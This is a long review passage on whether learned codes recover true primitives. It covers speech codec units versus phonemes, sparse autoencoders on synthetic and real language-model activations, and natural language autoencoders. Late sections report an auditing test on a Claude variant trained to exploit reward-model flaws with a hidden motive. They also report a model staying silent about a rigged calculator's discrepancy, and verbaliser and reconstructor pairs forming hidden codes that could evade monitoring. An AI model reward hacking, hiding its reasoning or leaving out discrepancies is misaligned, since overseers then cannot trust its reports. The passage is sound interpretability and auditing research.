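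These figures come from only two sentences, each read by more than 50 people. A code that occurred at just one point in a sentence, for whatever reason, would predict the phoneme there almost perfectly. Saloev and colleagues found evidence that the codes depend on context in this way, since the two sentences had almost no codes in common for several phonemes, including "s". Har-Tuv and colleagues had left Mimi out of their comparison because it performed far worse than the other codecs in their tests. The score of 0.84 therefore doesn't show that Mimi's codes match phonemes better than those in the table.

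Avoiding reconstruction isn't enough to produce phoneme-like codes, as VQ-CPC's results with mixed speakers suggested. In *PairAlign* (2026), two sets of audio codes learned without phoneme labels or HuBERT-style targets had PNMI of only 0.15 and 0.08. The paper notes that HuBERT's targets, which assign a cluster to every short stretch of sound, bias learning towards phoneme-like segments. It describes its results as "emergent phonetic association, not recovery of a phoneme inventory".

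Codes that match phonemes may also reveal little about meaning, even though researchers often call HuBERT units "semantic tokens". *Speech Codec Probing from Semantic and Phonetic Perspectives* (2026) compared Mimi's representations with those of the corresponding text, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. Mimi scored 0.33, only 0.09 more than when the researchers paired speech with the wrong text.

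### Which mismatches reconstruction rewards

Reconstruction loss depends on how different two sounds are, not on whether the difference changes a word. Suppose a model has three codes for four equally common sounds: the "t" of "top", the "t" of "stop", and the vowels of "bit" and "bet". On some acoustic scale, the two kinds of "t" differ by 4 and the vowels by 2. If two sounds share a code, the decoder does best by producing the midpoint between them.

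| Sounds that share a code | Squared errors for the four sounds | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| The two kinds of "t" | 4, 4, 0, 0 | 2 |
| The two vowels | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 |

The first arrangement matches English phonemes, but the second has a lower loss. The second arrangement gives "t" two codes and makes "bit" and "bet" indistinguishable. A fourth code would separate the vowels and reduce the loss to zero, but "t" would still have two codes.

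Reconstruction therefore favors several codes for one phoneme whenever its variants sound different enough. Codes learned by prediction often have the same mismatch. In *Are discrete units necessary for Spoken Language Modeling?* (2022), 50 units corresponded clearly to phonemes overall, but several phonemes had no single unit of their own. *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training* (2025) found that with 250 WavLM clusters, each phoneme had its own group of units. Having several codes for one phoneme is a less serious fault than having one code for the different vowels in "bit" and "bet".

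Reconstruction also rewards codes that record the speaker's voice, because the voice affects the whole recording. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt speech from EnCodec's first codebook alone, and the result scored 0.92 for similarity to the original speaker, where 1 is a perfect match. Speech rebuilt from HuBERT units scored 0.77.

Giving the decoder the speaker's identity removes most of this reward, but the codes may still carry some information about the speaker. A probe could still identify the speaker from van Niekerk and colleagues' VQ-VAE codes 65.8% of the time, down from 98.8% before the codebook lookup. *Kanade* (2026) similarly uses a separate branch for the constant features of a recording, so that the codes can mainly represent the changing content.

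Neighbouring sounds affect the codes for two reasons. First, they physically change the sound being encoded, as in the "s" of "soon", so encoding that change lowers the reconstruction loss. Second, a code can cover more than one phoneme. Each Mimi code covers 80 milliseconds, about the average length of a phoneme in the two test sentences, and its boundaries rarely line up with a phoneme's. Saloev and colleagues argue that this makes the ABX test unsuitable for Mimi, because the code for a middle sound also encodes parts of the sounds around it.

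Codes produced at a higher rate can split a phoneme into parts. A "t" begins with a short silence while the tongue blocks the air, followed by a burst. The two parts sound nothing alike, so using separate codes reduces the loss, and the loss doesn't reward keeping one code throughout. Chorowski and colleagues discouraged this splitting by randomly replacing codes with their neighbours during training, so that each code had to remain useful for slightly longer. At 50 codes per second, this raised phoneme accuracy from 46.5% to 56.1%. When they slowed the codes to 25 per second, the model tended to skip short phonemes.

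Dividing phonemes into smaller units can be useful. The conventional speech recogniser that Chorowski and colleagues used to align their phoneme labels distinguishes 5,760 sound states, because its designers found that it helped to separate the parts of each phoneme and the contexts in which it occurs. Accuracy gains from a larger codebook began to level off at about 4,000 codes, which Chorowski and colleagues note is roughly the same number.

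## Sparse features inside language models, tested on synthetic data

Speech researchers can compare codes with a list of phonemes, but nobody has a similar list for what a language model represents internally. The model turns each word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers, called an activation. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to break activations into features that might correspond to ideas such as "legal language" or "a date in the future". Sparse autoencoders also learn by reconstruction, so they could rebuild an activation accurately from the wrong features. To find out how often this happens, several groups have made artificial activations from features they chose themselves.

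### From one symbol to a few active entries

A VQ-VAE replaces each vector with a single codebook entry. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, adds together a few entries from a large dictionary, each multiplied by its own strength. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, explain that this design rests on the superposition hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and an activation is the sum of the few features present:

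x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

Here fᵢ is the direction of feature i and aᵢ is its strength, which is usually zero. There can be many more features than dimensions, so their directions have to overlap.

An SAE processes an activation in three steps:

1. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix and adds a constant to each result, which gives every dictionary entry a score.
2. A sparsity rule sets most of the scores to zero. The scores that remain are the strengths, z.
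3. The decoder multiplies each active entry's direction by its strength and adds up the results to produce x̂.

In the original design, training reduces the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

where the constant λ sets the penalty on strengths. Newer designs mostly limit the number of active entries directly. TopK keeps the k highest scores for each activation. BatchTopK keeps the highest scores across a whole batch, so some activations get more entries than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry. Matryoshka SAEs must also reconstruct the activation from only the first part of the dictionary, which encourages them to put general features there.

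The code is therefore only partly discrete, because the set of active entries is discrete but their strengths are continuous. Choosing 20 entries out of 3,200 allows about 5 × 10⁵¹ sets. The recovery question is the same as for a codebook, with the true features as the primitives. An SAE recovers a feature if one of its entries, at any position in the dictionary, points in nearly the same direction. Researchers measure how closely the directions match with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

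Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, mention a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million entries, of which about 12 million were ever active. A dictionary's size doesn't show how many features the model has, because many entries may overlap.

### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

An SAE that can use only a few entries at a time seems likely to reconstruct badly if its dictionary is wrong. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on synthetic activations built from 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. Each feature had a 0.625% chance of being present, so an activation contained 20 features on average, with strengths around 1. They gave every SAE 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active entries, matching the generator's number of features and average number active.

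They measured reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with at least one entry was above 0.8.

BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs each explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. TopK recovered 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to find them. Korznikov and colleagues attribute its success to the strict limit on every activation, which allows fewer alternative solutions.

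In a second experiment, some features were much more common than others, as they seem to be in real models. The most common appeared in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about 3 per million. All four methods now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%, almost all of them common ones.

The range of frequencies helps explain how reconstruction can be fairly good when recovery is so poor. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An SAE therefore loses little reconstruction accuracy by ignoring the rest, even though an analyst might be looking for a rare feature.

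One objection to both experiments is that an SAE that reconstructed almost perfectly might have to find the true features. These SAEs left more than a quarter of the variance unexplained, whereas the true features, with the right ones active, would explain all of it.

### Near-perfect reconstruction from the wrong features

Overlap between features makes a sparse autoencoder (SAE) less likely to recover the true ones. Suppose three features lie in a plane, at angles of 0°, 30° and 60°. An activation that contains only the 30° feature, with a strength of 1, equals the sum of the 0° and 60° features, each with a strength of about 0.58. An SAE could therefore reconstruct the activation perfectly while reporting two features that it doesn't contain.

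A preference for fewer active entries would favour the correct answer in this case. But if an SAE can use many entries at once, almost any dictionary can reconstruct the data. For example, 65 suitably spread directions can be combined with positive strengths to build any vector in a 64-dimensional space.

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) found that trained SAEs can behave much like this. The generator had 256 features in 64 dimensions, and in most experiments some features appeared only when a particular other feature did. Plascencia trained 200 SAEs of the original design, from 20 random starting points for each of ten combinations of settings. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, with roughly 0.1% or less of the error from always outputting zero.

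Plascencia counted a run as a full recovery if each of the 256 features had its own entry with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. None of the 200 runs met this standard. Together, the runs made 215 of 51,200 possible matches, or 0.42%. The standard is strict, but even at 0.90 the best combination of settings matched an average of only 34 features per run.

Training for twice as long made almost no difference in the setting where Plascencia tried it. None of another 3,300 runs with a more common training procedure achieved full recovery, although 1,100 of them used dictionaries with only 128 entries, too few to succeed. Doubling the dictionary from 256 to 512 entries helped more, but only raised the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6%.

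However, these codes were hardly sparse. The SAEs used about 75 to 123 entries per activation, while the generator used only 4 to 8 features. The results answer the objection about imperfect reconstruction, but they don't show that an SAE could reconstruct equally well from the wrong features while using as few entries as the generator. Even the largest penalty on strengths only made the strengths smaller, without making the codes sparser.

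### Merging features that occur together

Sometimes the wrong features have a lower loss than the right ones, especially when features occur together. Suppose the features "animal" and "dog" point along perpendicular axes. Half of the activations contain only "animal", (1, 0), and half contain both features, (1, 1).

An SAE with a single entry can choose the best strength for each activation, but it can only reconstruct points along one line. The table gives the squared error for four possible directions.

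| Direction of the entry | "Animal" only | "Animal" and "dog" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Animal", 0° | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Mixture, 32° | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Equal mixture, 45° | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| "Dog", 90° | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The best direction mixes the two features, at about 32°. It reconstructs neither kind of activation perfectly, but its average loss is less than half that of the entry for "animal". The reason is the same as in the gripper and curtain example, where the best code recorded the direction in which the pictures varied most.

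*Feature Hedging* (2025) calls this problem hedging and attributes it to the combination of squared error and too few entries. In its experiments, the loss was lowest between "parent alone" and "parent plus child", as in the table. If two features tend to occur apart, the single entry for one of them subtracts some of the other instead. In that case, an SAE with enough entries for both features learned them correctly.

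But when one feature never appears without the other, extra entries may not be enough. With two entries, the SAE can reconstruct every activation perfectly in at least two ways, and the penalty on strengths decides between them:

| Dictionary | Strengths for "animal" only | Strengths for both features | Average total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Animal" and "dog" | 1 | 1 + 1 | 1.50 |
| "Animal" and "animal with dog" | 1 | 1.41 | 1.21 |

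The second dictionary has a lower penalty because it needs only one active entry to represent a dog. The Neural Theorizer's preference for short programs could favour a code for "down-left" in the same way.

Plascencia cites a proof, from a research agenda by Levine, that a merged dictionary of this kind is the best solution for two such features. But none of the 200 trained SAEs contained an entry that met Plascencia's definition of a merged pair, even when every feature belonged to a parent and child pair. The proof assumes the best possible code for each activation, whereas an SAE's encoder only estimates it, and the experiment used 256 features instead of two. So it is unclear whether training failed to find the best solution or the best solution in this setting was not a merged dictionary.

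### A larger test with related features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) combines overlap, correlation and a shortage of entries in one benchmark. Its generator has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 present at a time. Of these, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which "golden retriever" might sit below "dog" and "dog" below "animal". A feature can appear only if its parent does, and two features with the same parent never appear together.

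The recommended SAE has only 4,096 entries, so at most a quarter of the features can have an entry of their own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they expect SAEs for real language models always to have fewer entries than the model has features.

They measure recovery in three ways:

- The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, pairs each entry with a different true feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The score is the average cosine similarity of the pairs.
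- Uniqueness finds the closest true feature for each entry, counts how many different features this produces, and divides by the number of entries.
- F1, the score used earlier for the action probes, here treats each entry as a detector for its closest feature.

Among the SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs had the highest F1, about 0.88, even though their reconstruction was poor. Probes trained with the true labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so a simple detector could read the information, but the SAEs didn't fully separate it. Allowing more entries to be active reduced missed features but increased false alarms.

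Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations best but recovered the true features poorly. They choose entries one at a time, each time taking the one that explains most of the remaining error. To find out why they reconstructed so well, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features into fewer dimensions, which made the features overlap more. The other methods then explained less of the variance, but Matching Pursuit explained more, while its MCC and F1 fell. This is good evidence that it was using overlap to build activations from the wrong features, much as in the earlier example with features at 0° and 60°.

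With more strongly correlated features, the SAEs explained more of the variance, but their F1 fell slightly, as one would expect if they were merging features.

Reconstruction isn't always such a poor guide. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four methods on the same benchmark and measured the average similarity between each true feature and its closest entry. With 20 active entries, the two scores put the methods in the same order:

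| Method | Fraction of variance explained | Average similarity to the closest entry |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 |

Matryoshka ranks last here, although it had the best recovery in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments. The two groups used different measures and training settings, so neither ranking necessarily holds in general. Shi and colleagues also warn that recovery percentages from different synthetic tests aren't directly comparable.

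### When two runs must learn the same dictionary

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that, under certain conditions, two SAEs trained on the same kind of data must learn nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and sign of the entries. Each SAE must have at most k active entries, and four further conditions must hold:

- Both SAEs reconstruct almost every activation with a small error.
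- Entries that are active for the same activation, or for either of two activations, are nearly at right angles to each other.
- The active sets are varied. Any entry is sometimes the only one that two activations share, and any two entries sometimes occur apart.
- The strengths within each active set also vary enough.

The second condition is a version of the restricted isometry property from signal processing. If D is the dictionary and z is any combination of the entries in question, then

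(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some small δ. In other words, adding up the entries must roughly preserve the length of the code. The features at 0°, 30° and 60° violate this condition. The combination with strengths 0.58, −1 and 0.58 adds up to zero, although the code itself has a length of about 1.29.

"Animal" and "dog" violate the third condition, because any two activations that share "dog" also share "animal". The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for true features nested in this way, which is where the incentive to merge features is strongest.

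The theorem is about agreement between runs, which is statistical identifiability. If the true features also met all the conditions, they could take the place of one of the two SAEs, and the other would have to recover them. But nobody can check this for a real language model, because its true features are unknown. Nelson and colleagues also prove that a stable dictionary isn't enough, because for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct equally well but activate different entries.

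To meet the conditions more closely, they made three changes to a TopK SAE. They allowed negative strengths, penalized pairs of entries that are far from perpendicular, and replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its answer five times. They then trained each version several times on synthetic activations made from 4,096 random features in 768 dimensions, and on real activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. The table shows how much the active sets overlapped between runs, where 1 means the sets were identical.

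| Version | Synthetic error | Synthetic overlap | Pythia error | Pythia overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.11 | 0.166 | 0.40 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.318 | 0.49 | 0.177 | 0.63 |
| Penalty added | 0.318 | 0.49 | 0.179 | 0.53 |
| Five-step encoder added | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.148 | 0.38 |

On synthetic data, the complete version was almost perfectly stable. The comparison is a little unfair to ordinary TopK, because the true strengths were often negative and TopK allows only positive ones. In a harder synthetic test with clustered features, the overlap was 0.87.

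On Pythia, the five-step encoder had the lowest error but the least stable codes, and the same was true on DINOv2, an image model. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training is the remaining obstacle, since the encoder is flexible enough in principle.

### Reproducibility on real models

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that SAEs trained from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. An analyst who finds an interesting feature in one SAE might therefore not find it in another that reconstructs the activations just as well.

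Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether more data would help. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each one with an SAE trained on 500 million. They matched the encoders and the decoders separately, and counted a feature as shared only if both matches picked the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, the results were:

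| Training activations | Shared features, BatchTopK | Shared features, original design |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

At the smallest size, reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million SAE, and it barely changed after 25 million. A researcher who stopped training when reconstruction levelled off would therefore stop long before the features became reproducible.

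Runs with different starting points might agree even less. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the features have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same random values.

The disagreement between runs is partly systematic. Ghosh and colleagues cite Gerasimov and others, who found that unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and tend to fall in groups that span the same region in every run. Different runs may therefore divide the same region along different axes, as in the rotation of size and brightness.

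### Random directions in real language models

Researchers can also test an SAE without knowing the true features by comparing it with one that can't have learned them. Korznikov and colleagues made three such baselines for Gemma-2-2B. One kept the decoder's directions fixed at random values, another did the same with the encoder's, and a third let the decoder's directions move but kept their cosine similarity with their random starting values at 0.8 or above. Training adjusted everything else as usual.

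They compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs on reconstruction and two standard tests. Sparse probing measures how well a single entry detects a concept, such as a person's profession. Guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing changes entries to alter one fact, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan, and checks whether other facts about Paris stay the same. The table gives the results for BatchTopK with 160 active entries.

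| Version | Fraction of variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions close to random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In a third test, a language model wrote a description of each entry, and a second copy of the model used the description to predict which passages would activate the entry. These descriptions are labels added after training, not part of the code. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% of the time for the one whose directions stayed close to their random starting values.

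Random directions can do well at probing partly because, with 73,728 of them, some are likely to respond to a given profession by chance. A good score therefore doesn't show that training produced a feature for that profession.

Across three sites in two language models, fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, so Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the baselines "match" them is too strong. Shi and colleagues point out that the baselines still learned a good deal, because training adjusted whatever wasn't frozen. They also cite a different test, in which GPT-2 has to complete a sentence with the right person's name. SAEs with random directions were much worse than trained ones at controlling its answer.

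The baseline with the best editing score is also less random than it sounds. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random start and reach 0.6 with any feature at right angles to that start, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. This baseline could have learned a rough version of many real features. The baseline with completely random directions is a cleaner test, and it came close to the trained SAE on probing but not on editing.

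### Checking the benchmarks against known features

The baselines suggest that the standard tests may not measure recovery at all. Chanin checked three of these tests by training 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known, and comparing each SAE's test scores with its MCC and F1.

Sparse probing scores tracked MCC reasonably well for features that the SAE was large enough to include, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 depending on the task and the number of entries used. But sparse probing couldn't distinguish good SAEs from mediocre ones. With 16 entries, almost every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, even though MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

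Another test, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier that confuses two concepts because they always appeared together in its training data. The experimenter deletes the SAE entries most associated with the unwanted concept and measures how much of the confusion disappears. Chanin also scored a perfect SAE, built from the true directions and strengths of 4,096 features. It ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs at the test's standard setting. SAEs with better recovery tended to score worse with 500 entries deleted.

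A third test, targeted probe perturbation, checks whether deleting entries for one category harms detection of that category more than detection of others. At the test's standard setting, its scores had almost no correlation with MCC. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both deletion tests.

Chanin couldn't check causal editing or written descriptions on synthetic data because they need a real language model or real text. These are two of the tests on which the random baselines scored well, and they remain unvalidated against known features. Reconstruction error was the most precise measure for telling SAEs apart, but that precision doesn't help if the SAEs it separates don't differ in how well they recover the true features.

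### How far the synthetic results carry over

Some results on the synthetic benchmark SynthSAEBench match those from real models. In both settings, Matryoshka SAEs identify concepts well but reconstruct activations poorly, Matching Pursuit SAEs do the opposite, and supervised probes outperform SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a minimum standard. SynthSAEBench contains the kind of features SAEs were designed to find, so a method that fails on it is unlikely to succeed in a real model.

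Methods that succeed on synthetic data may not succeed on real language models. TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 synthetic features when all were equally common, but on Gemma it was no easier to distinguish from the random baselines than the other methods were. The five-step encoder's codes were nearly perfectly stable on synthetic data but the least stable on Pythia. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some real features may not be single directions, and that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated.

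Models trained to play board games fall between the two extremes, because the network learns its own representation from lists of moves but the experimenter knows the position of every piece. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Karvonen and others trained SAEs on a chess model and scored them in two ways. Coverage measures how well single entries identify properties of the board, and board reconstruction measures how well the most precise entries together predict those properties in new games.

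| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Best SAE | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAE on an untrained chess model | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Probes trained with labels | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Here the SAE clearly found something that the chess model had learned, since it did far better than an SAE trained on a random network, but it missed much of what the probes could read. The scores also need careful interpretation, because pieces often stay on their starting squares and are easy to guess. At an early layer where probes found little information about the board, SAEs still scored 0.52 for board reconstruction. The score fell to 0.01 when the experimenters excluded pieces on their starting squares.

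## Text as the code: language models that describe their own activations

A sparse autoencoder's entries have no names, so after training a person or a language model must work out what each one means. A natural language autoencoder avoids this step by using English text as the code. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, introduced the method. Anyone can read the descriptions, but training mainly rewards reconstruction, so the descriptions may not be true.

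### From an activation to text and back

The system has two parts, a verbaliser and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the language model under study. It works as follows:

1. The model under study reads some text. The researchers record its activation, h, at one token (a word or piece of a word) and at one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the network.
2. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt in which h takes the place of one token, and writes a description, z, of a few short paragraphs.
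3. The reconstructor reads z and outputs a list of numbers, ĥ. It receives neither the original text nor h.

The reconstruction loss is

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

taken over many activations and over the descriptions the verbaliser might write for each. The fraction of variance explained is 1 − L / V, where V is the loss from always guessing the average activation. If V is 0.50 and L is 0.20, the fraction is 0.60.

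Unmodified copies of the model can't do this. The verbaliser has never received an activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a "warm start". They cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to write these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. At this stage the system explains about 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. Claude sees only the text, so its summaries are guesses about what the activations contain.

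Reconstruction training then updates both parts on every batch. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which adjusts its weights to bring ĥ closer to h. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning instead, because gradients can't pass through a choice of words, much as they can't pass through a codebook lookup. It tries different descriptions, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The score for a description is −‖h − ĥ‖².

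Suppose the verbaliser writes four descriptions of one activation, and the reconstructor's errors are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. The average error is 0.4, so training makes the first description more likely and the last two less likely, regardless of whether any of the four is true.

This training raised the fraction of variance explained to between 0.6 and 0.8 in the versions for three Claude models. An extra penalty kept the verbaliser's writing close to the style it had after the warm start.

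### Words already have meanings

Suppose that the activations come from only two kinds of text, recipes and football reports. Two systems could describe them like this:

| Original text | Description, system 1 | Description, system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | "A recipe" | "A football report" |
| Football report | "A football report" | "A recipe" |

If each reconstructor learns how its own verbaliser uses words, both systems have zero loss. The difference between them would be a harmless renaming in a codebook, but in English it makes every description from system 2 false, and a reader would have no reason to suspect that the words had swapped meanings.

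The warm start makes such a swap unlikely, because the reconstructor begins as a language model that already connects the word "recipe" with recipes. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the reconstruction objective does not require a description to be readable or to relate to the activation's content. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while reconstruction kept improving.

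The verbaliser could also do well by copying the original text. It can't copy everything, since its descriptions are shorter than many of the training texts, but it does sometimes quote whole sentences.

### Editing a description to change what the model does

If a description captures something the model uses, editing the description should make it possible to change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with a couplet whose first line ends "had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the verbaliser's description already contained that word at the end of the first line. The test had three steps:

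1. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
2. The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into activations, and the researchers subtracted one from the other to get a direction.
3. They added this direction to Claude's activation at the end of the first line and let it finish the poem.

When the added direction was strong enough, Claude stopped using "rabbit" and mostly rhymed with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. Replacing the activation entirely with the one rebuilt from the edited description did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme.

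The edit might have made the word "mouse" more likely, whatever Claude had planned, because the edited description contained that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Claude for an odd number, but the prompt also contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Claude almost always gave an even number. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting direction. Claude gave odd numbers more often, and a random direction had a smaller effect. However, Claude's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the experiment through Anthropic's public interface.

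Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, suggest a weaker reading of the experiment. The added direction contains the content of the edit, so Claude may respond as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. On this reading, the experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn words into directions with suitable effects, but not whether the original activation represented a belief, an instruction or a tendency to give a certain answer.

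### Confirming descriptions with other evidence

Some descriptions led to findings that the researchers could check independently. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and before any obvious clue in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language. This strongly supports the descriptions' usefulness, because the search could easily have found nothing.

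In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer beforehand. An attribution graph, a separate method that traces which internal features contributed to the reply, pointed to the same conclusion.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also describes a test in which an AI auditor examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. This version had been trained to exploit supposed flaws in the reward model, the system that scores a language model's answers during training. It developed dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and the auditor had to find their common cause. Auditors with the new tool succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Auditors without the tool succeeded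 less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

The improvement is clear, though the auditor still failed in at least 85% of cases. The verbaliser also began as a copy of the altered Haiku, so it had already learned about the supposed flaws, and its descriptions could draw on that knowledge as well as on the activation. This might not matter to an auditor, but it makes the result weaker evidence that the descriptions report what is in each activation.

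### How often the claims are false

The rhyme experiment also produced an invented quotation. One description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt.

To measure how common such errors are, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations into separate claims and compare each with the original text. The text supported 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of claims about particular people or things, and 24% of claims about details. False claims were usually related to the text's subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

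Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a single true claim harmed reconstruction most, deleting a related false claim harmed it less, and deleting an unrelated false claim harmed it least. The pattern was too noisy to identify which individual claims were true.

Šekrst and Geld argue that this order reflects closeness to the subject. If the reconstructor responded to truth, a false claim about the right dynasty would be no more useful than one about football. They also point out that the share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and checking anything important by another method.

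### Rewording and reordering

A verbaliser and a reconstructor might develop a hidden code, in which particular word choices stand for things a reader couldn't guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Each change reduced the variance explained only slightly, and this reduction didn't grow during training. Most of the useful information therefore seems to be in the descriptions' meaning.

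Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found much the same in a released version for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model. The paper measured how far each change to the text moved the reconstructed activation, as a share of the distance to a different conversation's reconstruction. A paraphrase by another language model typically moved it by 2.1%, but 5% of paraphrases moved it by over a quarter of that distance. Shuffling the words moved it by 15.2%.

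But paraphrasing can preserve false claims as well as true ones. If system 2 describes a recipe as "a football report", changing this to "an account of a football match" keeps the false meaning, and the reconstructor may still connect it with recipes. Paraphrasing can therefore detect a code based on the choice of words, but not one based on the choice of false claims.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, showed that false statements can become part of a code. Dingeto trained small models on stories and marketplace descriptions generated from a template, so every fact was known. In all five runs of standard training, the verbaliser and reconstructor came to rely on some false statements. In one case, the statement concerned a detail the model hadn't yet processed, so the activation couldn't have contained it.

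Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately. Among statements about the details used in these codes, the share that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True statements still helped, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse; the codes were specific to the pair that had trained together.

### Identifying an activation without describing it correctly

Šekrst and Geld distinguish between picking out an activation and explaining what it does. In their example, a description contains two claims, that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the mention of these words alone. If so, the claim about softening bad news could be false or missing without affecting the loss.

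Denamganaï tested a simpler version of this, using claims about the text of a conversation. In one example, the original description was that the user was asking about trademark compliance, and the altered version changed "trademark" to "copyright". The reconstructor turned each description into an activation, and Denamganaï counted how often the activation from the original description was closer to the real activation than the one from the altered description.

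| Rival description | Original came closer |
|---|---|
| Description of another conversation | 320 of 320 comparisons |
| Same description with one claim changed | 60.2% |

Guessing would score 50%, and the 95% confidence interval for the second result runs from 47.1% to 72.8%. The descriptions therefore identified the right conversation every time but gave little help rejecting a false claim about it. Changing one claim increased the reconstruction error, measured as an angle between activations, by an average of 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase increased it by an average of 1.78 degrees. A true description in new words could therefore have a larger reconstruction error than a false one that kept nearly all the original words.

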